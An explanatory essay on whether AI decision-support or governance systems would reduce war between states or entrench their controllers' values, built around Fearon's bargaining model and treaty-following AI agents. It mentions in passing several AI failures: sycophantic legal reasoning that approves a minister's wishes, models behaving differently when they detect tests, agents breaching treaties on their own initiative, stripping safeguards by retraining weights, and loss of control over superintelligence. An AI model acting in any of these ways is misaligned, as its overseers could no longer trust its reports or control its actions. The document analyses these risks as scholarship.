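# Would AI systems that advise or govern states reduce war, or entrench the values of those who control them?

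## What these systems are and why states fight wars

Governments use artificial intelligence to help them judge what other states are doing and may do next. Some writers propose giving AI systems much wider powers, up to enforcing agreements between states. People disagree about whether such systems would make war rarer, and whether they would entrench the values of whichever state, leader or company controls them. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind, or different ideas of why states go to war despite the harm it does them.

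### Advice and authority

A decision-support system gives officials assessments, predictions or recommendations while people make the decision. A governance system has authority to make or enforce public decisions itself, including agreements between states. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use decision-support systems, but a governance system with power over war and peace is still a proposal. Either kind counts as a national system if one state controls it or had it built for its own use. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), the introduction to a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war, mentions a clear example, Defence Llama. The company Scale AI adapted it from Llama 3, Meta's general-purpose language model, for American national security work, and promoted it to military planners as a help in planning operations and understanding an adversary's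 weak points.

Most public argument about military AI concerns how armies fight, including their use of weapons that pick their own targets and of the software that recommended targets to Israeli forces in Gaza. A state's decision to start an armed conflict, known as the resort to force, comes earlier and falls under different law. The United Nations Charter forbids the resort to force, with stated exceptions, while international humanitarian law governs states' conduct once fighting begins. Diplomacy on military AI has dealt almost entirely with the fighting. Erskine and Miller point out that a declaration on responsible military AI, which 51 states signed in 2023, treats the subject as one of weapons and humanitarian law. A "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul a year later goes a little further by listing a lower threshold of conflict among the risks.

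On their account, AI could enter the decision to fight by two routes. The first is automated self-defence, in which a state lets a machine respond to an apparent attack without waiting for a person. Two navies' uncrewed submarines might misread each other and exchange fire, or a program might answer a cyber attack with one of its own. Either would be escalation (a move to a more severe level of force) that no official had chosen. Such a machine has real authority, as a governance system would, but only over a narrow class of events.

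The other route is advice, with people making the final decisions. Intelligence agencies already use AI to collect and sort the material on which leaders rely. The consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have also reportedly tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for existing AI "imminent and inevitable", though they grant that this claim is still speculative. They point to the spread of AI into medicine, aviation and criminal justice, each state's fear of falling behind its rivals, and the commercial interest of the companies that sell the systems. These are good reasons to expect more AI advice, but they don't show how much weight a leader would give it.

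Governments separate advice from authority most firmly when nuclear weapons are involved. The United States has pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of such decisions. Erskine and Miller think the pledge is necessary but doubt that it is enough. A president who can neither follow nor check a machine's analysis may end up just approving it. The decision-support system would then be acting as a governance system, although no one gave it that power.

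### Controllers, and what "aligned" leaves out

The controller of a system is whoever can set or change its goals. That may be the state, acting through its laws and institutions. It may be a leader or faction within the state, whose interests may differ from the country's. Or it may be the developer, the company that built the system.

States contain factions, which discussions of AI and war often overlook by treating "the United States" or "China" as one mind. The US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, many of them protective of their own territory. Erskine and Miller think such bodies would probably build separate AI systems for their own purposes, so that a president in a crisis could receive conflicting recommendations from different systems.

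Developers can control a chatbot quite directly. They commonly give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of these prompts, notes that the prompts reflect developers' preferences, and that developers seldom disclose them and can easily alter them. If a ministry bought advice from such a system, the developer could change the system overnight unless the ministry's contract or engineers prevented it.

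A 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic suggests that a state can prevail over an AI developer in court and still depend on it. Anthropic, whose Claude models were the first of their type on the US military's classified networks, refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Trump administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that a federal judge called the government's conduct retaliation, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, concluded that no single supplier should be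 able to decide how the armed forces operate. Yet Toh and Mullins write that by late October the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

When a system could have several controllers, calling it "aligned" is incomplete without saying with whom. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals whatever harm it does to others, from social alignment, in which it takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a social network's recommendation system is directly aligned because it holds users' attention, as its owner wants, but socially misaligned because it increases political polarisation. The same would be true of a national system that helped its government take a border province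 with little loss, because the people across the border are among those affected. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, but concede that these could be different parties, as they were in the Anthropic dispute.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) discusses a scheme by Gabriel and Keeling in which alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Each pair has its own relationship. For a system that advises on war, "society" would have to include a foreign society as well. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that values abstract enough for everyone to share, such as justice or welfare, are too coarse to determine what a machine should do. Aligning a system with "the values of humanity" would therefore not settle a dispute between two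 governments that both value peace and justice but disagree about who should hold a province.

### War as a failed bargain

Political scientists commonly analyse that sort of disagreement as a bargain that may or may not succeed. In the best-known version of this idea, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys lives and wealth, and both sides would do better to reach the same settlement without it. Leaders know this beforehand, so an explanation of war has to identify what stops them from making the deal. Many familiar explanations do not. For instance, no world government exists to prevent war, but that alone gives two states no reason to fight when an agreement would leave both better off.

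In the model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole prize. Whoever wins, A loses cA by fighting and B loses cB, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets p − cA from war and B gets 1 − p − cB. A therefore prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers one if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both states prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war. This bargaining range has width cA + cB, so some peaceful deal exists as long as fighting causes any loss.

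Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 to each, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the losses from fighting would be 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. A will accept any share above 0.5, and B will accept any share above 0.25, which leaves up to 0.75 for A. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore better than war for both states.

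In the model, a state's cost of war is what it loses by fighting relative to how much it cares about the prize, so two states with little at stake have high costs even if the war would be small. Fearon also assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be split. Even when a prize looks indivisible, as the Spanish throne did in the quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War, states can usually make a compromise possible by adding money or concessions on other issues. Where they cannot, he suspects the reason is domestic politics more than the nature of the prize.

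The range can vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, B believes A's chance is 0.5, and the costs are as before. A will accept no less than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and B will concede no more than 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. No division satisfies both, although each is reasoning correctly from its own estimate. The range disappears when A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate by more than the combined costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.25. If B had put A's chance at 0.6, the gap would have been 0.2, and both sides would have accepted any share for A between 0.7 and 0.75.

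### Why bargains fail

By Fearon's definition of rationality, two rational states with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, each must have private information, something it knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot check. Both would gain by sharing this information, but they don't share it honestly because each also wants a good deal. A state that can win concessions by sounding strong or determined will sound that way whether it is or not, so its rival discounts what it hears.

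In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin gave the warning little weight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Japan had no good way to show Russia how strong it was. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved, but telling Russia this would not have helped. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to prepare. States can make their words more credible through costly actions such as mobilising troops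 or stationing them abroad, but Fearon observes that the signals that persuade often carry a real risk of war.

War can break out even when both sides agree on the odds. In the example with p at 0.6, suppose A does not know whether war would cost B 0.15 or only 0.05. B would concede up to 0.75 if its cost is high, but only up to 0.65 if it is low. If A demands 0.65, it gets that share for certain. If A demands 0.75 and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B's cost is high, it can expect 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675, where 0.5 is A's expected return from war. The larger demand has a slightly higher expected value, so a rational A makes it and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. Asking B does not help, because B would claim a low cost in either case.

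Another obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. States face the same problem when striking first gives a large advantage. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking and 0.45 by waiting to be attacked, then, at the same costs, A needs a share of at least 0.65 to be content not to strike, but B would rather strike than concede more than 0.6. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so extreme, even in 1914. He thinks it more plausible that they shrink the range of deals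 both sides would accept, which makes the other obstacles harder to overcome. He finds that preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, has been more common, and he attributes it to the same inability to make binding promises.

By design, the model excludes leaders who reason badly and leaders who gain from wars while others suffer the harm. Jervis (1988) examines bad judgement in *War and Misperception*, using "misperception" broadly to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgements of how others will react. Before the First World War, every participant expected a short war, and Germany expected Britain to stay neutral. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Misperception differs from private information because a government may already have the evidence and misread it.

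Correcting such errors would not always have prevented war. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 with no confidence of winning, because its leaders thought their position was getting worse. And if Britain and France had understood Hitler, Jervis argues, they would have fought him earlier, when the balance favoured them. An AI adviser that read foreign leaders accurately might therefore sometimes recommend war. Its usefulness would also depend on what was preventing a settlement. Better analysis could correct a misreading, but it would be less able to uncover facts that a rival was trying to conceal, and on its own it would not make a rival's promises binding.

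None of this lets anyone predict a particular war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) accepts that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but denies that they are sufficient. He compares explaining why one crisis ends in fighting and another does not to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A single war averted or begun on an AI's advice would therefore be weak evidence about how AI affects war in general.

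### What the schools of international relations would expect

Fearon's model takes as given what states want and whom they regard as rivals. The main schools of international relations address those points more fully, and Kardumyan's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on International Relations* discusses the development of AI in relation to those schools.

Realists hold that states have no authority above them and must protect themselves, so when one state arms, others feel threatened and arm too. This pattern is known as the security dilemma. Realists would expect AI to alter the balance of power and feed arms races, and *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines* treats both ideas as a useful starting point.

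Liberals think trade, international institutions and governments answerable to their citizens can restrain war even without a world authority. They would expect AI to affect the risk of war through those restraints. It could strengthen them by making treaties easier to verify, for instance, or weaken them by making leaders less dependent on the public.

Constructivists argue that shared ideas, including norms about when force is acceptable, shape what states want and whom they count as enemies. They would look at whether AI changes these norms. McCauley (2026) raises a similar concern in *Promise or peril?*, arguing that AI in decision support could shift the thresholds of warfare.

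### Less war, and whose values

Whether AI reduces war is a separate question from whose values prevail, as the bargaining model shows. Suppose AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9 and leaves the costs of fighting unchanged. B could now expect 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05 from fighting, so it would rather give up the whole prize. If both sides know this, and B has not attacked while its odds were better, peace holds and A gets as much of the prize as it wants. Conversely, states with evenly matched AI systems could preserve many different sets of values and still fight often.

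There are four positions on these two questions. The first is that AI would prevent wars, either by giving leaders better information, as Sticher expects in *War and peace in the age of AI*, or by enforcing agreements that states cannot now trust each other to keep. The second is that rival national systems would cause wars, because each would serve one state's aims and together they could escalate a crisis faster than people could settle it. The third is mainly a worry about entrenchment, in which AI makes a controller's values hard to change or remove. In the extreme case, called lock-in, AI fixes those values permanently. The fourth is that states could align AI systems with values that several of them share, and so gain some of the peace without letting a single controller set its terms.

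## The case that AI systems would prevent wars

Optimists think AI could remove both obstacles to a settlement in Fearon's model. If two rivals trusted the same AI system, it could give them a single estimate of how a war between them would go. And if AI systems kept to an agreement even if their governments ordered them to break it, states could believe promises that no court or police force can enforce. In either case, the states could reach a settlement without changing what they want.

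### An estimate that both sides trust

In the earlier example, A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, so no division satisfies both. If both governments consult a forecasting system that they trust, and it estimates A's chance at 0.6, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 is again better for both than fighting.

The estimate can prevent war even if it is wrong. If A's true chance were 0.7, the two states would still settle, because each decides by what it believes. They don't have to agree exactly either. Because the combined costs of war are 0.25, the system only has to narrow the gap between their estimates from 0.3 to below 0.25. A small reduction in disagreement could therefore avert a war between states that are already close to a deal, as long as both trust the system.

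Some evidence links better information about rivals to less bloodshed. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay, cites a finding by Early and Gartzke that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to get into military disputes with high casualties. This is weak support, since states that can afford satellites differ from others in many ways, and the essay questions whether the benefit would carry over to AI. As its rivals get better at predicting, a government that wants a good bargain has a reason to make itself harder to predict. In a model by Meirowitz and Sartori, states that begin with no secrets about their strength may create some, for instance by arming in unpredictable ways. The essay concludes that better prediction would probably reduce wars between a great power and a much weaker state, but would change little between two great powers, where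 a war would do the most harm.

The two sides might also each run their own "national" prediction service and trust its forecast, much as people took sides over rival models during the pandemic. A and B would then still have estimates of 0.8 and 0.5, perhaps held with more confidence than before. And some leaders gain from a war whatever its likely result. A reader of the essay commented that a dictator may start a war to suppress dissent at home, and that an accurate forecast of defeat might not stop him.

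### Why a state would still hide its strength

A state that is stronger than its rival thinks seems to have good reason to prove it. Game theorists have found that when people can prove what they know, they often end up revealing all of it. The strongest have the most to gain from proving their strength, so they do. Observers then lower their estimate of everyone who stays silent, which gives the next strongest a reason to offer proof, and so on. But this breaks down when the proof would reveal something an enemy could use, as Japan's would have before 1904.

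*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries in this position. The second country may be weak or strong, and it has a vulnerable point in one of two places. If it lets inspectors in to see how strong it is, they will also find the vulnerable point.

A numerical example shows how this leads to war. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.5 against a strong one, and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak. With the same costs as before, a weak B would concede up to 0.95 and a strong B up to 0.65. A is sure to get 0.65 if it demands that much. If it demands 0.95, it can expect 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84, where 0.4 is its return from fighting a strong B. Since 0.84 is more than 0.65, A demands 0.95, and they fight if B is strong.

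A strong B could avoid this by inviting the inspectors, but they would also reveal its vulnerable point. Suppose A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.1 from a surprise attack there, while A would lose 0.08 by attacking the wrong place. As long as A has to guess, it can expect to lose by attacking, but once it knows the place, it will attack. After the inspection, A would offer a strong B only 0.35, which is what B could get by fighting, and B would then lose 0.1 in the surprise attack. B therefore keeps quiet and goes to war, because that leaves it with 0.35 instead of the 0.25 it would end up with if it proved its strength.

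An AI adviser could make matters worse even if its only aim were to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games a well-informed AI leaves the defender worse off than having no AI. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which makes a minor attack that causes the defender a loss of 1. If an AI knows the truth and can announce it, it says so when the defender is strong, and the attacker stays away. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack that causes a loss of 4. The defender's average loss rises from 1 to 2. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to silence, but without that commitment the AI has a reason to speak whenever the defender is strong.

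### Disclosure with conditions attached

Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each side discloses its secrets only to a rival that has already committed not to misuse them. Each country hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other country's device before acting. Country B's device reveals B's strength and vulnerable point only if country A's device is certain to offer an agreed split and not exploit that point. Otherwise, B's device reveals nothing and plays whatever strategy leaves A worst off.

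Suppose the agreed split gives A 0.8 if B is weak and 0.55 if B is strong. A's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.75. If A sends a different device, B rejects every offer and A can expect only 0.64 from the war that follows. The split gives a weak B 0.2, compared with 0.05 from war, and a strong B 0.45, compared with 0.35. Neither side gains by switching to another device. A weak B can't pass itself off as strong, because the device can disclose only the truth.

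DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this works in general. Any achievable outcome can be stable if it gives each side at least as much as it would get when the others punish it without revealing their secrets. That includes every such outcome that wastes nothing on fighting. But their theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the two sides will choose. In the example, A could expect 0.84 from its hard demand when there were no devices, so it might well hold out for a better split than 0.75. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that the two could still fail because they don't agree on a target for their devices.

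The commitments could also become circular, since each device's action depends on the other's. One solution is a pair of programs that simulate each other. With a small probability ε, a program discloses and cooperates without checking. Otherwise it does so only if the simulation shows the other program doing the same. Both programs use the same random signal, so they stop checking at the same point and the chain of simulations ends. A player can still gain by cheating, but by at most ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where ū is the largest payoff any player could get. If ε is 0.01, that is about 2 per cent of ū.

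DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present human institution or AI system meets the conditions. A country would have to show that the program it shared was really the one in charge, and share it without revealing the secrets inside. They suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the box would delete its contents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that an AI system could also commit to erasing what a rival had shown it, whereas a human inspector can't forget on request. Either method would remove much of the risk of disclosure, but only for governments that trusted it.

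### Agents that obey a treaty

Even with better information, states may fail to reach a deal if they can see that a rival will later have reason to break it. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a remedy for this kind of commitment problem, which is to use AI agents that obey their state's instructions except where they would breach a named treaty. As states rely more on AI agents for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations, they will be able to do less without them. If the agents refuse to break a treaty, the state's promise to keep it becomes easier to believe.

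Maas and Olasunkanmi also argue that agents without this constraint would make states' promises harder to believe than they are now. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and some fear prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government would not refuse, leak or fear prosecution. It might even break a treaty on its own initiative if that suited its government, and other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered it.

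Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, have a treaty not to attack each other's early-warning systems, the satellites and radars that detect missile launches. During a crisis, a minister in A orders an AI agent to use a cyber attack to disable B's air defences along the border. Before accepting the order, the agent checks it for conflicts with the treaty and finds that one of the targeted radars also detects missile launches.

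The agent then works out what the treaty requires, including whether the pledge covers only radars built for early warning or any radar that contributes to it. It considers the treaty's wording and purpose, and any rulings by a tribunal the two states have set up. It estimates the probability that the attack would be a breach, and refuses if this exceeds the level of legal risk the treaty allows, for example if the estimate is 40 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent. It may also suggest a lawful alternative, such as leaving that radar off the list.

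Such a pledge could restore a bargaining range that the advantage of striking first had eliminated. In the earlier example, A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, which left no division that both would keep to. Suppose that much of this advantage came from blinding the other side, and that without blinding, A's probabilities would be 0.65 and 0.55. A would then accept any share of at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. B could expect 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.3 from striking first, so it would concede up to 0.7. Any share for A between 0.55 and 0.7 would therefore keep the peace.

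But the agent's refusal would not stop the minister from sending a human crew to bomb the radar, or from using another agent that doesn't follow the treaty. The pledge is therefore most useful against actions that people could not carry out without AI, and does little to prevent a missile strike that officers could order by telephone.

### Who interprets the treaty, and who answers for the agent

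Treaties are often vague, and each government would like its AI agent to read them in its favour. In one of two approaches that Maas and Olasunkanmi consider, the agents could apply the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Those rules base interpretation on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose and how the parties have applied it since. A state could manipulate the evidence of how the parties have applied a treaty by flooding the internet with false accounts, as a pro-Russian network has done with political news, producing up to 10,000 articles a day.

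Alternatively, the parties could write their own rules of interpretation and create a tribunal whose rulings are final. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, such as whether a dual-purpose radar counts as early warning, and the agents would follow those rulings. This seems the better choice for a pledge about war, because no one will have time to litigate during a crisis. But the tribunal's rulings might drift from what the parties meant, and the parties might then withdraw.

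AI systems can already write fairly good arguments in international law. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading contest in the field, and received average to superior marks, with some close to perfect. The judges thought the legal analysis was weaker than the organisation and clarity. In other experiments, Deeks and Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of international law, then reach an answer without using it. Models also tend to give users the answers they want, and a treaty-following agent with this tendency would conclude that whatever its minister wants is legal. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the answers, even if nobody can confirm how the agents reach them. They think present systems are too unreliable to use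 in this way.

If an agent did disable the radar, B would want to know who was responsible. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body, set out the rules on state responsibility in 2001 with human officials in mind. Its commentary says that an act of a state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that the rules can still cover AI agents, because the state gives them their instructions and computing power and can switch them off. They would not make the agents legal persons, since that would distance a state from what its agents do. It would be simplest for the treaty to make each party answerable for its agents. This would also close a loophole, because a sophisticated agent might otherwise reason that the treaty doesn't bind it because it isn't a state.

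### Other ways to make a promise believable

Treaty-following AI is one of many possible commitment devices, which are ways of binding oneself that others find credible. Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys these devices for advanced AI systems that must deal with each other when none is dominant. Early writers on AI safety often imagined that such systems would read each other's code, which would suit compact, orderly programs. Today's systems are instead huge networks that learn from data, and they may be as hard to read as brains.

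The systems could instead build an arbitrator with much more computing power than any of them and let it judge whether each intends to keep its commitments, but this could take a lot of resources. Relying on chains of trust would take fewer. If systems A and C each have good reason to trust system B, then B can vouch for one to the other, though whether such links exist is largely a matter of luck.

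Simple automatic mechanisms are easier to believe. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation with very little human involvement. But such a device does what it was built to do even in circumstances its builders did not imagine, and early-warning systems have given false alarms. Delegation, in which someone appoints an agent whose goals differ from their own, is more flexible. A company might appoint a manager whose only task is to keep it in a market, so that rivals expect it to stay and fight. Treaty-following AI is a form of delegation and has the usual weakness that outsiders must be sure the agent has the goals its principal describes.

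Reputation can also keep people honest when they expect to deal with each other again. It is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because a state that could eliminate its rival would have no future dealings with it to protect. Leskelä finds serious drawbacks in every device, but thinks several together might work. The survey also gives optimists some encouragement, because AI may help more with promises than with threats. Checking a commitment often takes effort from both sides, and the target of a threat has little reason to help. Simple automatic devices are an exception, and commitments made with them can cause conflicts as well as prevent them.

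### An enforcer for rival powers

*Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that develops an idea of the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, makes a much more ambitious proposal. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", a preventive war between a declining power and a rising one. AI systems would negotiate a settlement between the rivals and check the private information it depended on. They would then govern in the fullest sense, controlling enough military force to make both sides keep to the settlement.

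The essay compares an AI system that enforces agreements between countries to the state. Two citizens can rely on a contract because the state will punish whoever breaks it. The American states solved a similar problem among themselves by handing their military power to a federal government, but rival great powers have never trusted any institution with that role. They might trust an AI system because it could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no group of human officials can offer.

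The AI systems would have to be able to construct such a deal, and people would have to trust them. Opposed goals are only a small obstacle to the deal itself. Suppose A and B want a prize that they can't divide, and A would win a war for it with probability 0.6. They could hold a lottery with the same odds. Because neither would suffer losses from fighting, A could expect 0.6 of the prize's value instead of 0.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.25. This fails if one side values the other's losses for their own sake, though the essay treats that case as contrived. A government could also forbid its AI systems to bargain, but its leaders might then negotiate directly or use different systems.

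On trust, the essay predicts that armies and economies will come to depend on AI, so leaders will already rely on the systems that recommend the deal. This is less persuasive than the argument about lotteries. A president who trusts his own country's AI has no reason yet to trust his rival's, or a new one that will control both countries' weapons. The essay suggests that the two sides could train the enforcer together and keep joint custody of its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Each side would still be vulnerable while handing over its forces. Starting with small agreements that grow into larger ones, as the essay expects, would at least limit how much either side risked at each step.

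The author calls the idea speculative and guesses, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful AI systems could construct these deals. Nobody knows when they could do it. The essay suggests that "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice", but also that building the deals and the trust could be slow, and one state might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. Rapid change makes commitment problems worse because today's balance of power is a poorer guide to next year's, though the author thinks it also increases the pressure to negotiate. A reader objected that rising stakes could just as easily make the fear of losing intolerable and end "in fire", and that the essay needed to explain why AI would improve coordination faster than it increased that danger. The essay doesn't settle this. The author also warns that a settlement would serve whoever held power at the time and could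 lock in their goals.

### What a rival would have to check

All these schemes require B to know what A's machines will do. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a demanding case, in which the United States is about to obtain AI that might let it overpower its adversaries and wants to persuade them that it won't. If it relied on the design of its AI systems to persuade them, an adversary would have to believe both that the American systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to help with such an attack and that the United States has no other powerful systems.

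State A could easily show state B an approved treaty-following agent, but it is harder to show that A is actually using that agent. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to drop its safeguards, so a check may soon be out of date. Inspectors could compare the weights running in a data centre with the approved copy. Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that agents could connect regularly to a certified server, which would audit samples of their legal reasoning.

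Neither method finds an agent in a building that B doesn't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore includes among its goals locating the computers used for AI, confirming that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. Maas and Olasunkanmi think a state would struggle to hide large data centres from spies and from analysis of the electricity grid. But running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one, and a single secret cyber attack might not need a large site. Systems for cyber attacks would matter most to a pledge about early warning, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that some checks would miss AI that its owner never makes public, including these systems.

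Even if B had the right weights, it could not read A's intentions from them. Leskelä points out that biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm and still don't understand most of how they work together. A reader replied that the map leaves out the strength of the connections, while a copy of an AI model would be complete. With such a copy, B could run the model through thousands of imaginary crises and see when it broke the treaty. The results would be much better evidence than the weights alone, but some models change their behaviour when they detect a test.

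The inspection could be dangerous for A, which would be handing over a valuable model and perhaps the means to build a better one. If B learned exactly when A's agents would refuse to fire, it would also know when it could attack most safely. This is the same problem as B's vulnerable point, and it gives both sides a reason to want conditional disclosure before they allow inspections.

AI systems already help to build their successors, so an agent that obeys the treaty might help to produce one that doesn't. Patell and Guest consider requiring every model to refuse to work on a successor that lacks the same guarantee, but they think this would be extremely difficult and could leave people unable to correct a model whose goals had turned out to be wrong.

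### How much verification is enough

The best reply to these problems is the argument in *Freeing Thucydides* that an agreement needs only enough verification to be better than the alternative, which may be a war. States have signed useful treaties without being able to check directly what each other's leaders were thinking.

In Patell and Guest's model, B can start a preventive war now and lose c, or wait and lose a larger amount, V, if A gains overwhelming power and uses it against B. If the probability of that is q, B does better to wait as long as q × V is less than c. For example, if c is 20 and V, the loss of B's independence, is 100, B will wait if q is below 20 per cent.

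Several things would have to happen for B to suffer that loss. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any state such an advantage, a 60 per cent chance that A would be the one to get it, and a 90 per cent chance that A would then use it. The product of these, q, is 27 per cent, and B attacks. If A's assurances lower the last figure from 90 to 60 per cent, q falls to 18 per cent, and B waits. The assurances prevent war even though B still thinks that A would probably abuse its power if it could.

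Some assurances would lower that last figure more than others. Spending money to show good faith does little, because an aggressive state would gladly pay the same amount to avoid an attack while it was getting stronger. Patell and Guest find more promise in measures that would make later aggression difficult or more harmful to the aggressor. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Or it could build weapons that work only under certain conditions. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be much easier to build and check than a weapon that fires only after an enemy attack. The missile needs only to detect its location, whereas the other weapon has to recognise an attack, and either side might try to fool it. Patell and Guest regard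 most of these ideas as speculative and very unlikely to win political support today.

A's commitments may also need to hold for only a few years, if B expects to catch up by then. But reassurance becomes very hard if progress in AI convinces B that the advantage is real and that A is about to have it. The first two probabilities then rise to 100 per cent and, by the same arithmetic, B would wait only if it put the chance of A using its power below 20 per cent. B would have to make that judgement about a government that had never held such power before.

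## The case that rival national systems make war more likely

Rival national AI systems could lead to war even if each did exactly what its government wanted. One state might attack a rival before AI made the rival too strong to resist. Both might let their systems make decisions faster than people can follow, or use them to bind themselves to incompatible demands. AI might also lead governments to expect few losses or an easy victory.

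### Attacking before a rival becomes too strong

If a state expects its rival to overtake it, and the rival has failed to reassure it, the state may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields 1 a year. Each values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the province permanently is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now. The winner would keep the province, and B would lose 1 from the fighting whether it won or not, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B.

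Suppose also that A's new AI systems will cut B's chance of winning to 0.2 by next year. A war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to B, so A would have no reason to concede more than that then. A's best offer now is all of this year's yield. That offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B, which is less than the 4 that war now is worth, so B attacks. If B's chance will fall only to 0.45, a war next year would be worth 3.5 to B, and A's best offer now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, so B accepts it.

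Neither state is hiding anything or making a mistake. Both would be better off if A gave B half the yield every year, which would be worth 5 to B, but A will have reason to break that promise once it is stronger. The speed of the change matters as much as its size. B will tolerate a fall in its chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.43 within a year, but no further. If that chance fell to 0.2 over five years, by 0.06 a year, A could compensate B each year and the two would never fight.

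*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could upset the balance of power in this way. It is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state whose AI systems could do AI research without human help might leave its rivals far behind within months or years. It could then develop weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. A state that lost control of a superintelligence could also endanger every other state, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* points out.

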